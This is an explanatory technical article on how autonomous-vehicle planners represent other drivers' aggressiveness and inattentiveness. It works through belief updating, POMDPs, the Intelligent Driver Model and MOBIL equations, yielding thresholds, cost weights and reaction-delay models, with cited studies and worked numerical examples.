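# Modelling the Aggressiveness and Inattentiveness of Human Drivers in Autonomous-Vehicle Decision-Making

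## What is a driver disposition parameter, and why would a planner want one?

A driver disposition parameter is a number in a model of human driving that represents how a particular person tends to drive, such as how hard they press for space or how likely they are to have their eyes off the road. Engineers of autonomous vehicles use these parameters to predict what nearby drivers will do next. The subject draws on traffic engineering, traffic psychology and the mathematics of acting with incomplete information. The parameters describe other people on the road, and a separate setting controls how boldly the autonomous car drives.

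An autonomous car is nearing the end of a motorway on-ramp, and the only gap in the next lane is just in front of a stranger's car. The autonomous car signals and edges towards the line.

When an autonomous car signals to merge ahead of another car, a timid driver will ease off, and the autonomous car should go at once, because if it hesitates, both cars will slow down for each other. An aggressive driver will speed up to close the gap, so it is better to drop back and merge behind. A driver who is looking at a phone won't notice the signal and will hold their speed, so the merge is safe only if the gap is already long enough. All three drivers could be in the same position at the same speed when the indicator starts to blink.

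A disposition parameter represents that difference in a form a computer can use. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated freeway traffic in which a timid driver prefers to stay 2 seconds behind the car ahead and an aggressive driver prefers 1 second. At 30 metres per second, those gaps are 60 metres and 30 metres.

### From sensing to planning

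Software for an autonomous car usually turns raw sensor readings into a manoeuvre in stages. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, sorted 200 published models of driver behaviour by the stages they serve. The software first estimates where the surrounding vehicles are and how fast they are moving, which is called state estimation. It then estimates what each driver intends and what sort of driver they are. Motion prediction uses these estimates to work out likely future paths, and the planner chooses the car's next manoeuvre to fit them.

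A driver model is the rule that links the middle stages, turning a guess about the person into a forecast of the car. Brown and colleagues break it into four functions. The observation function, $G$, determines what the driver can see of the traffic. The update function, $H$, describes how that changes the driver's mental state, and the policy, $\pi$, determines how the driver then uses the pedals and the wheel. The function $F$ is ordinary vehicle physics. To predict a few seconds of traffic, the software can run the four functions in order for every car, move all the cars forward one step, and repeat from the new positions until the end of the prediction window.

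In this breakdown, aggressiveness belongs mostly in $\pi$, because two drivers who see the same gap can act differently. Inattentiveness fits more naturally in $G$ and $H$, since a distracted driver might have yielded willingly if they had noticed the merging car. Brown and colleagues note that most motion prediction models hold each driver's intentions and traits fixed for the whole prediction window. This is a fair approximation for temperament over five seconds but a poor one for attention, since someone looking at a phone may look up after two.

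### What a driver is trying to do, and how

Brown and colleagues distinguish a driver's physical state from their internal state. The physical state covers position, heading and speed, which sensors can measure. The internal state is everything in the driver's head that affects their driving, including intentions and traits. An intention is what the driver is trying to do, such as take the next exit or let someone in. Traits shape how the driver does it, and the review counts fatigue and distractedness as traits, as well as skill, preference and style.

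Intentions and traits are easy to confuse because aggressive drivers often intend not to yield. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) gives every simulated driver two separate hidden labels, one for conservative or aggressive and one for yield or not yield. All four combinations are possible. An aggressive driver may let a car in because the queue ahead has stopped anyway, and a conservative one may refuse because a lorry is close behind. A planner that estimates only the intention can handle the next few seconds, but the trait also helps predict what the same driver will do at the next gap.

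Researchers have modelled traits less often than intentions. In the 2020 review, 107 models estimate intentions and 45 estimate traits. Nearly all of the 45 estimate a single best value for each trait without representing its uncertainty, and only a few include a parameter for whether the driver is paying attention.

### Aggressiveness

Traffic psychologists have not agreed on what aggressive driving is. Finley, Hanson and Green (2023), in *Understanding Aggressive Driving and Ways to Reduce It*, collected the competing definitions for Montana's transport department. Some require the driver to intend harm, or at least knowingly disregard safety. Others count any dangerous driving, whatever the intent. Finley and colleagues favour the definitions that require intent, and add that the behaviour must affect somebody else, so speeding on an empty road is risky but not aggressive. They also concede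 that nobody can tell from observation alone whether a given driver meets their definition.

That concession is decisive for an autonomous car, which can only observe other drivers' behavior. Shinar, one of the psychologists in their review, offers a more usable distinction. Instrumental aggression is whatever a driver thinks will get them past an obstacle, such as cutting in or weaving through traffic, while hostile aggression aims to hurt whoever is causing the frustration. The engineering sense of aggressiveness is close to instrumental aggression. It means a tendency to put one's own progress ahead of safety margins and other drivers' progress. It leaves out motive, so a driver who closes a gap because they are late gets the same number as one who closes it because they resent being passed.

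That simplification leaves out hostility. A hostile driver may pull in front of the autonomous car and brake on purpose, losing time in the process, and a parameter for progress-seeking would not predict this. The omission is probably tolerable for merging. One definition in the review, from Ontario's transport ministry, lists unwillingness to cooperate with motorists who cannot merge as an aggressive act, which describes the on-ramp case.

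Aggressive driving is also widespread rather than confined to a small, separate class of drivers. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage* (2025), a survey of 3,020 US drivers, 96% admitted to aggressive driving or road rage at least once in the previous year, and 11% to violent behaviour. Because one incident in a year was enough to count, these figures are a poor guide to the odds of aggression at any one merge, but they support rating drivers on a sliding scale rather than labelling them aggressive or not. Drivers' stated motives included getting somewhere sooner, teaching others how to behave and responding to a perceived threat. The strongest predictor of frequent aggression was how aggressively other people in the area drive, which suggests that an autonomous car's starting assumptions should vary by city.

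### Inattentiveness

The standard starting point here is a taxonomy by the psychologist Michael Regan and colleagues. As Fernández, Usamentiaga and colleagues (2016), in *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms*, report it, inattention means "insufficient or no attention to activities critical for safe driving". Distraction is one form of it, in which something else draws the driver's attention away. Hanowski (2011), in *Towards Developing a US-EU Common Distracted Driving Taxonomy*, sets out the full list of five:

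- **Restricted attention**: something biological gets in the way, such as eyes closing with fatigue.
- **Misprioritised attention**: the driver concentrates on one part of driving and misses a more important one.
- **Neglected attention**: the driver does not look, often because they expect nothing to be there, as at a level crossing where trains are rare.
- **Cursory attention**: the driver looks, but too hurriedly, as with a rushed shoulder check before a merge.
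- **Diverted attention**: distraction in the everyday sense, of which the phone is the obvious case.

Hanowski's team tried to sort video of real driving into these categories and found that the categories overlap. In one recording, two cars left a highway and came to a yield sign. The second driver glanced over their shoulder for oncoming traffic, saw none, kept rolling, and hit the first car, which had stopped. That crash fits misprioritised, neglected and cursory attention about equally well. Fernández and colleagues relay a more basic criticism, that the categories come from studies of crashes and near-crashes. Drivers cannot attend to everything, and often it is clear only after an accident what they should have attended to.

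A planner can avoid some of this because the reason a driver failed to notice is of little use to it. On the ramp, it needs to predict whether the driver will respond to the merging car, and how late. The working definition of inattentiveness in driver modelling is therefore a lasting or momentary failure to perceive and respond to what matters on the road.

A camera pointed at the other driver's face would help a planner judge whether that driver has noticed the autonomous car, but the driver may look at the car without noticing it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) explains that gaze is weak evidence of awareness because people miss things in plain sight when they are thinking about something else. Many collisions at T-junctions happen because a driver looked towards an approaching motorcycle or car, failed to see it and pulled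 out.

Aggressiveness and inattentiveness each have a lasting and a passing form. Psychologists distinguish trait anger, a lasting tendency to become angry while driving, from state anger, a reaction to a particular event. A questionnaire called the Attention-Related Driving Errors Scale measures the lasting form of inattentiveness. *Chronic, but not acute, fatigue predicts self-reported attentional driving errors in mothers* describes its 19 items, which cover unintended errors such as driving past a familiar destination or missing a car on the approach to an intersection. A high score indicates that a person is easily distracted, but not whether they are distracted at a given moment.

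The trait governs how often the state occurs. Even a very distractible driver watches the road much of the time, and a careful one sometimes looks down. In a three-second merge, the state is nearly all that matters, but the trait is more useful to a car that follows the same vehicle for ten minutes. Brown and colleagues classify fatigue and distractedness as traits, along with driving style, so "trait" can refer to a momentary condition in the engineering literature.

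### Hidden states and beliefs

Sensors can measure the stranger's speed to good accuracy. They cannot measure the stranger's aggressiveness, which the car can only infer from how the stranger drives. Quantities of this kind are hidden states. Since the car cannot look up the value, the sensible thing to carry is a belief: a probability for each value the hidden state might have. Each new observation shifts the belief by Bayes' rule,

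$$P(\text{type} \mid \text{observation}) \propto P(\text{observation} \mid \text{type}) \times P(\text{type}).$$

The driver model supplies the first factor on the right, the chance that a driver of a given type would do what the car has just seen. Suppose the autonomous car signals and the stranger simply holds their speed. With numbers invented for illustration, the update looks like this:

| Type of driver | Belief before | Chance that this type holds speed | Belief after |
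|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| Aggressive | 30% | 70% | 48% |
| Inattentive | 20% | 90% | 41% |

One observation has nearly ruled out a timid driver, but it provides almost no help in telling an aggressive driver from an inattentive one, because the two can behave identically for a second or so. If the driver then accelerates into the gap as the autonomous car edges over, aggression becomes the much more likely explanation. Practical systems often represent the belief about a driver's disposition as a large set of weighted guesses, a method called a particle filter.

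A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard mathematical form for choosing actions based on a belief. Sunberg and Kochenderfer define it by seven elements, each of which has a counterpart on the ramp. The states combine every car's position and speed with every driver's hidden parameters. The autonomous car's actions are to speed up, slow down or change lane. A transition model, which includes the driver model, gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function scores the outcomes, for instance by rewarding a completed merge and penalizing one that makes anyone brake hard. The observations are the sensor readings, which here include the positions and speeds but not the hidden parameters. An observation model gives the probability of each reading in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less than early ones. A solution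 is a policy that assigns to every possible belief the action with the highest expected total discounted reward.

### What watching can and cannot settle

An autonomous car can reduce some of its uncertainty about another driver by continuing to watch them. Uncertainty that more information can reduce is called epistemic, and uncertainty that no information can reduce is called aleatory. Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat uncertainty about a driver's disposition as epistemic. For example, ten seconds behind someone who tailgates and weaves is good evidence about what they will do at the next gap. The small random variation in how anyone presses a pedal is aleatory. Inattention involves both kinds of uncertainty. The car can observe that a driver drifts and corrects late, and so is probably distracted, but it cannot predict when their phone will next buzz.

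A planner that ignores this difference tends to err in one of two ways. If it treats every driver as average, it predicts that an aggressive driver will make room as most people would, and it moves into a gap that is about to close. The other error is to treat every driver as the worst case. Taken literally, this rules out driving at all, since nearly any nearby driver could force a collision by trying to. A milder version produces a car that waits on the ramp for a larger gap than any human would demand. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017) describes autonomous vehicles of its time as typically too conservative, which makes them less efficient, less comfortable and sometimes physically dangerous. The danger arises partly because other drivers also have to predict what the autonomous car will do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions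 for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a car that hesitates between yielding and going confuses the people around it and can cause an accident.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulated a version of each mistake with a car that had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. The planner that assumed every driver was normal usually reached the far lane, but it caused many unsafe events, defined as hard braking or dangerously slow driving by any vehicle. The cautious planner had a model of the full range of drivers on the road and did not strictly assume the worst case. It planned as though each driver's character were drawn afresh at every step, so it could not use a driver's past behaviour to predict what that driver would do next. It kept the traffic safe, but it reached the far lane in at most 80% of runs, however they weighted safety against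 progress.

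## How is aggressiveness written into a driver model?

The simulated drivers on that freeway followed two formulas that traffic researchers devised to model traffic flow. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another car, and its companion, MOBIL, determines when the driver changes lane. A modeller makes a simulated driver aggressive by choosing the formulas' parameter values, since neither formula has a term called aggressiveness.

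### Following the car ahead

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the IDM to reproduce the kinds of congestion they had seen on German freeways. The model gives a car's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a_{\max}\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\bigr],$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, from bumper to bumper. The other symbols describe the driver. The hardest acceleration they will use is $a_{\max}$, and $v_0$ is the speed they would choose on an empty road. The exponent $\delta$ controls how the acceleration fades as the car gets close to $v_0$. The gap the driver wants at that moment is $s^*$, which has its own formula:

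$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the jam distance, the space the driver leaves at a standstill. $T$ is the time gap they like to keep, $\Delta v$ is the speed at which they approach the car ahead, and $b$ is the deceleration they find comfortable.

The bracket in the acceleration formula starts at 1, which means full acceleration, and two terms are subtracted from it. The speed term reaches 1 when the car reaches $v_0$, so on an empty road the acceleration falls to zero at that speed. The gap term grows as the actual gap shrinks below the desired one. The driver brakes once the two terms add up to more than 1.

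Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, explain why $\delta$ is usually 4. If $\delta$ were 1, acceleration would fall steadily from the moment the car moved off. If it were very large, the driver would hold full acceleration up to $v_0$ and then abruptly stop accelerating. They expect real behaviour to lie between these extremes, and they use 4 for every driver, timid or aggressive.

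### Changing lanes

MOBIL stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". It applies two tests to a possible lane change. Both rely on IDM accelerations, which the simulator calculates once for the present positions and once as if the car had already moved over. The safety test protects the driver who would end up behind:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}.$$

The tilde marks an acceleration after the change, $n$ is the new follower, and $b_{\text{safe}}$ is the hardest braking the lane-changer is willing to impose on them. If the change passes that test, the incentive test compares gains and losses:

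$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}.$$

The subscript $c$ denotes the driver considering the lane change, and $o$ denotes the old follower, whom that driver would leave behind. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the driver cares about the other two drivers. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes for a trivial gain.

Suppose a driver stuck behind a lorry would gain 0.6 m/s² of acceleration by changing lanes. A car in the next lane, which had been holding a steady speed, would have to brake at 0.8 m/s², and the car currently behind the driver would gain 0.1 m/s², so the other two drivers would lose a net 0.7 m/s². With $p = 1$ the total is −0.1 m/s² and the driver stays in lane, whereas with $p = 0$ it is 0.6 m/s² and the driver changes lanes.

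Politeness $p$ can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) describes a driver with $p$ above 1 as altruistic and one with $p$ below 0 as malicious, because a negative value rewards the driver for making others brake. MOBIL can therefore model a hostile driver, whom the usual engineering sense of aggressiveness leaves out. Sunberg and Kochenderfer, however, keep $p$ between 0 and 1.

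### Three drivers in eight numbers

With $\delta$ fixed, the two formulas leave eight numbers to choose. Sunberg and Kochenderfer chose these:

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Time gap $T$ (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Jam distance $s_0$ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
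| Comfortable braking $b$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness $p$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe braking $b_{\text{safe}}$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lane-change threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The numbers interact, so the difference between two drivers on the road can be larger than any single row suggests. Take a driver who is following a car at a steady speed. The acceleration and the closing speed are both zero, and the IDM then gives the gap directly:

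$$s = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_0)^4}}.$$

At 25 m/s, the timid driver settles 92 metres behind the car ahead, the normal driver 48 metres and the aggressive driver 27 metres. These distances differ by a factor of more than three, although the desired time gaps differ only by a factor of two. Most of the additional difference comes from desired speed. The timid driver is already close to their desired speed at 25 m/s, so they have little acceleration left, and even a distant car ahead cancels it.

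Now suppose an autonomous car, also travelling at 25 m/s, pulls in 20 metres ahead of each driver. By the same formula, the timid driver brakes at 5.6 m/s², the normal driver at 4.5 and the aggressive driver, who was already content with a gap of 27 metres, at only 1.5. Sunberg and Kochenderfer count braking above 4 m/s² as unsafe, so in this model the manoeuvre causes a safety violation in front of a timid or normal driver but not an aggressive one.

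That is almost the reverse of the problem on the ramp, where the aggressive driver is the one to worry about. They differ because the IDM describes how a driver responds to a car already in the lane and has no input for a car trying to merge from the ramp.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer chose the values partly for convenience. They took them from Kesting and colleagues and adjusted a few so that the normal driver would be exactly halfway between the extremes. In the original table, an aggressive driver stops 1 metre from the car in front. The adjusted version reduces that gap to zero so that the normal driver's 2 metres is in the middle.

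Other modellers assign different values to these driver types. *StylePredict* (2020) gives its conservative drivers a politeness of 0.5, which the table above assigns to a normal driver, and a safe braking limit of 3 m/s², which the table assigns to an aggressive one. Its aggressive drivers may force the car behind to brake at up to 9 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² that Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat as the physical maximum. A result about "aggressive drivers" from one simulation may therefore not apply to another that uses the same term.

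Researchers still use profiles of this kind. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) assigns every human-driven car a conservative, normal or aggressive profile that sets its IDM and MOBIL values together. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) varies only the time gap, using values fitted to recordings of American traffic, and holds the other IDM parameters constant to save computation. Its drivers can therefore differ in how closely they follow, but all have the same desired speed.

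Fitting the values to recordings makes them less arbitrary, but they still reflect more than the driver's character. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) found that fitted IDM values depend on the driver, the surrounding traffic and the types of vehicle involved. For example, someone who follows one second behind the car ahead in a dense queue may have no room to do anything else.

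### From eight numbers to one

Eight hidden numbers for every nearby car are a lot to estimate in a few seconds. The usual shortcut is to treat all eight as consequences of a single aggressiveness, $\psi$, which runs from 0 for the timid column of the table to 1 for the aggressive column:

$$\theta_i = \theta_i^{\text{timid}} + \psi\,(\theta_i^{\text{aggressive}} - \theta_i^{\text{timid}}).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is any one of the eight parameters. A driver with $\psi = 0.75$ wants to travel at 36.1 m/s, keeps a time gap of 1.25 seconds and has a politeness of 0.25.

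This makes estimation much easier, because the car can infer the other seven parameters from any one of them. If it sees a driver cruising at 36.1 m/s on an open road, it can predict how that driver will respond to a car cutting in, without having seen them do it. But this relies on the strong assumption that all eight parameters vary together, so the model can't represent a driver who likes to go fast but leaves plenty of room and lets people in. Whether real drivers' traits are so closely linked is an empirical question.

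Sunberg and Kochenderfer also simulated traffic in which the numbers line up only loosely. They used a copula, a way of linking several random quantities without changing how each one is spread on its own. To create a driver, the simulator draws eight values from a bell curve, with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair. It converts each value to a percentile, and then uses the percentile to place one parameter between its timid and aggressive ends. In symbols, the joint distribution of the eight percentiles is

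$$F(x_1,\dots,x_8) = \Phi_\Sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(x_1),\dots,\Phi^{-1}(x_8)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of one bell curve and $\Phi_\Sigma$ is that of eight correlated ones. Whatever the value of $\rho$, the population contains the same mix of desired speeds and the same mix of time gaps. Only the pairing changes.

Suppose a driver's desired speed is 37.8 m/s, nine-tenths of the way to the aggressive end. If the correlation $\rho$ is 1, their time gap must be 1.1 seconds. If $\rho = 0$, it could be anything from 1 to 2 seconds with equal probability, so knowing the desired speed doesn't help predict it. At $\rho = 0.75$, the intermediate value that Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested, the median gap is 1.17 seconds, and four in five such drivers have a gap between 1.04 and 1.45 seconds. This driver therefore probably follows closely, but the car shouldn't rely on that. The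 strength of the correlation also affects how much a planner gains from tracking its uncertainty.

This correlation across a population is easy to confuse with one that appears when researchers fit the IDM to a single person. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) reports strong correlations among the parameters fitted to individual drivers. These correlations show that different combinations of values explain the same driving about equally well, but they are not evidence that drivers who prefer higher speeds also prefer shorter gaps.

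A modeller can also calculate the single number from recorded motion, without a table of profiles. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, define a driver's aggressiveness as how much their acceleration varies, measured in standard deviations above or below the average driver's variation. In their model, a driver with a higher score responds more strongly to any difference in speed from the car ahead. At speeds between 10 and 22 m/s, a driver one standard deviation above average responds about 40% more strongly than a driver one standard deviation below.

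The score can be computed without judging what an aggressive driver is like, but it doesn't measure how much a driver presses for space. It would rate a nervous driver who keeps tapping the brake as aggressive and a tailgater who drives smoothly as calm. Abassi and colleagues sorted 3,050 drivers into conservative, normal and aggressive groups by the strength of their response, and classed just over half as aggressive.

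All these schemes give a driver fixed parameters, although the same person may drive differently after half an hour in a jam. Kesting and colleagues model this change, which they call frustration, by gradually lengthening the driver's time gap. In a long jam, the gap rises towards 1.8 times its usual value, with a typical adjustment time of five minutes. Their original table gives an aggressive driver a gap of 1.0 second and a timid driver 1.8 seconds, so after long enough in a jam, the aggressive driver keeps about the same gap as a timid driver normally does.

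### A threshold for yielding

Merging needs a model of drivers who react to a car before it is in their lane. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, built one for traffic moving at about 5 m/s with gaps that could be under 2 metres, so a car could merge only if another driver let it in. Their Cooperative IDM adds one parameter to the ordinary IDM, a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. Drivers on the main road yield if the merging car's time to reach the merge point is less than $c$ times their own. Otherwise they ignore it.

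Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, rewrote the rule in terms of aggressiveness by putting $1 - \psi$ in place of $c$. The driver yields if

$$t_{\text{merging}} < (1 - \psi)\, t_{\text{own}}.$$

A driver who is 4 seconds from the merge point and has $\psi = 0.25$ yields to any car that will reach that point in under 3 seconds. With $\psi = 0.75$, the limit is 1 second. If the autonomous car is 2 seconds away, only the milder driver yields. At $\psi = 1$ the limit is zero, so the driver never yields.

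When yielding, the driver treats the merging car as if it were already in the lane, at the same distance from the merge point, and follows it using the ordinary IDM. The threshold therefore determines only whether the driver yields, and how hard they brake depends on their time gap and the other IDM parameters.

The rule works like a switch, so many different drivers behave identically. When the driver is 4 seconds away and the merging car is 2 seconds away, everyone with $\psi$ below 0.5 yields in the same way. Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* that an estimate of the cooperation level should therefore not be expected to settle on the true value.

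An autonomous car can also make a driver stop yielding by hesitating. Bouton and colleagues estimate arrival times by assuming that each car keeps its present speed. An autonomous car 40 metres from the merge point at 20 m/s has an estimated arrival time of 2 seconds, and the driver with $\psi = 0.25$ makes room. If the autonomous car slows to 10 m/s at that moment, its estimated arrival time doubles to 4 seconds and the driver stops yielding. Real drivers may well do something similar, but in the model this behaviour follows from how arrival times are calculated. Bouton and colleagues concede that their model might not match human behaviour precisely, and value it for the range of behaviour it can produce.

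*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) extends the rule to several merging cars by having the driver consider the one whose arrival time is closest to their own. The least cooperative driver still carries on without yielding, but never speeds up to close the gap.

A more recent model does include that response. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, give each driver a hidden number $\theta$ that is −1 for a cautious driver and +1 for an aggressive one. When the autonomous car is a short way ahead in the next lane, the driver aims for the speed

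$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{AV}} + \theta\, v_{\text{offset}},$$

where $v_{\text{AV}}$ is the autonomous car's speed and $v_{\text{offset}}$ is a fixed amount. If the autonomous car is doing 20 m/s and the offset is 3 m/s, a cautious driver aims for 17 m/s and opens a gap, and an aggressive driver aims for 23 m/s and closes it. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a similar hidden number to choose between reactions once the two cars are close.

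The formula suits cars travelling at similar speeds. An aggressive driver who came up behind at 28 m/s would slow to 23 m/s, which hardly fits a driver determined to close the gap. Once the autonomous car is in the lane, $\theta$ drops out and both types of driver aim for the same following distance.

### A weight between progress and safety

A threshold states what the driver will do. The other common approach states what the driver wants and leaves the planner to work out what they will do. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, give each vehicle a running cost,

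$$J = (1 - \kappa)\,J_{\text{safety}} + \kappa\,J_{\text{efficiency}},$$

and assume that it acts to keep the total low. The aggressiveness $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1. The safety cost rises when a collision is only a few seconds away or the car strays from its lane, and the efficiency cost grows with the square of the shortfall from a maximum speed. Hang and colleagues wrote this for autonomous vehicles with different driving styles, but a planner can use the same form to predict a person. *TGLD* (2025) does so for lane changes, with a style factor of 0.7 for aggressive drivers, 0.5 for normal ones and 0.3 for defensive ones, in a payoff that combines safety, comfort and efficiency.

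Suppose, using invented numbers, that letting the autonomous car in has a safety cost of 0.1 and an efficiency cost of 0.6, while pressing on has a safety cost of 0.7 and an efficiency cost of 0.2. At $\kappa = 0.3$, the total cost is 0.25 for yielding and 0.55 for pressing on, so the driver yields. At $\kappa = 0.7$, the totals are 0.45 and 0.35, so the driver presses on. The choice switches at $\kappa = 0.6$. The model needs no explicit rule about merging, and the same driver would respond differently to a larger gap or a wetter road if the costs reflected those conditions.

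The weakness is that $\kappa$ has meaning only relative to the costs it multiplies. If a second modeller doubles the efficiency cost, the changeover from yielding to pressing on falls from $\kappa = 0.6$ to about 0.43. A driver with $\kappa = 0.5$ then presses on instead of yielding, although neither the driver nor the road has changed. An aggressiveness of 0.5 in one model therefore can't be compared with 0.5 in another. A related parameter, social value orientation, weighs the driver's own outcome against other people's rather than progress against safety.

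Some researchers represent a driver's preferences as rewards in a simulation, where a program learns by trial and error to drive accordingly. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues vary the reward a simulated driver receives for completing a merge. They expect a smaller reward to produce a less cooperative driver, because later rewards count for less. But this discounting seems to have the opposite effect, since a delay takes more value away from a larger reward. With this kind of encoding, it is worth checking how the trained driver behaves before trusting its label.

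Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained one neural network to drive every car in a scene. They gave each car ten reward weights and drew new values for each episode. The network receives these weights as an input, so it learns a range of driving styles. Adjusting the weights then produces aggressive, normal or cautious traffic without further training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained drivers in a similar way and confirmed that changing the weights varies their behaviour as intended.

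The labels still don't predict how difficult the traffic is for a planner. Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners in each kind of traffic, on two sets of 1,000 scenarios. On both sets, all five scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. Cautious cars may get in the way for longer, which would lower scores because a planner scores nothing in a scenario unless it reaches its goal.

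### Tailgating, refusing a gap and speeding

The encodings differ in which kinds of aggression they can produce:

| Encoding | Tailgating | Refusing a gap | Speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL values | Yes, through time gap and jam distance | No, every type ignores a car still on the ramp | Yes, through desired speed |
| Cooperative IDM | Only through its IDM values | Yes, by carrying on | Only through its IDM values |
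| Two types of Zhu and colleagues | No | Yes, by speeding up | No |
| Weight of Hang and colleagues | Not at matched speeds | Yes, if yielding costs more | Only if the maximum speed is above the limit |

The tailgating entry in the last row comes from how Hang and colleagues define the safety cost. Its following-distance term depends on the time until the two cars would collide, and counts only when the gap is shrinking. Two cars at the same speed incur no such cost even if they are a metre apart, so a cautious driver has no more reason than an aggressive one to drop back. *TGLD* avoids this by basing its safety payoff on the time gap.

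For an unfamiliar driver beside the on-ramp, the most useful single addition to the model is a yielding parameter, because the planner most needs to predict whether that driver will make room. It works best alongside the IDM parameters, since a driver who yields may slow gently or brake hard. Using both again raises the questions of how many parameters to estimate and whether a single aggressiveness value should set them all.

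In *Enhanced Mean Field Game for Interactive Decision-Making with Varied Stylish Multi-Vehicles* (2025), driving style sets desired speed, safety factors, the weight on interactions, readiness to change lane and reaction time. Including reaction time is questionable, because Abassi and colleagues found that their proxy for it showed no trend from conservative to aggressive drivers. This is a reason to model slow reactions separately from driving style.

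## How is inattentiveness written into a driver model?

The standard IDM assumes a driver who never looks away. It calculates acceleration from the current gap and speeds, so the simulated driver responds as soon as the car ahead slows and, in ordinary following, never hits it. Astarita and Giofré (2019), in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, point out that traffic simulators generally move vehicles so as to avoid crashes. The few collisions in their output come from inaccuracies in the software, not from simulated drivers' mistakes. Assuming constant attention also makes models less accurate in real traffic. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) found that driver distraction is associated with large differences between such models' predictions and drivers' actual behaviour.

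A modeller has to add inattention to a driver model. The usual options are to delay the driver's reactions, switch attention off for short spells, lower the driver's concern about collisions, or model where the driver is looking.

### A reaction delay

The simplest change makes the driver respond to the traffic as it was a moment ago. If $f$ is the IDM formula and $\tau$ is the delay, the acceleration becomes

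$$\dot v(t) = f\bigl(s(t-\tau),\ v(t-\tau),\ \Delta v(t-\tau)\bigr).$$

Driver models included time delays before the IDM. In the General Motors model of about 75 years ago, a driver's acceleration was proportional to the difference in speed from the car ahead, with a time delay (*Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, 2025).

*Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (Jami, Razzaghpour and colleagues, 2022) puts a delay back into the IDM to produce crashes for testing collision warnings. The simulated drivers take 1.4 seconds to notice a change and start reacting, then another 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. The 1.6-second total matches the 95th percentile in an earlier study of reaction times, so every simulated driver, including the attentive ones, reacts about as slowly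 as the slowest 5% of drivers.

Whether a delay of 1.6 seconds causes a crash depends on how closely the driver follows. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed $v$, and the gap between them is $vT$, so that $T$ is the actual time gap. The leader brakes to a stop at a deceleration $b$, and the follower brakes equally hard after a delay $\tau$. The leader covers a distance of $v^2/2b$ and the follower covers $v\tau + v^2/2b$. The braking distances cancel, so the follower hits the leader if

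$$v\tau > vT, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \tau > T.$$

If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s and both brake at 6 m/s², a following driver with a 1.6-second delay travels 40 metres before starting to brake. With a time gap of 2.0 seconds, or 50 metres, the follower stops 10 metres short of the leader. With a gap of 1.0 second, or 25 metres, the follower hits the leader 3.4 seconds after the leader began to brake, at a closing speed of 9.6 m/s.

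Aggressiveness shortens $T$ in this inequality and inattentiveness lengthens $\tau$, so a planner that estimates only one of them can't tell whether the driver is dangerous. Among the drivers that Sunberg and Kochenderfer defined, the normal one settles 48 metres behind the car ahead at 25 m/s, and the aggressive one settles 27 metres behind. With a 1.6-second delay, the normal driver would avoid a collision but the aggressive one would not.

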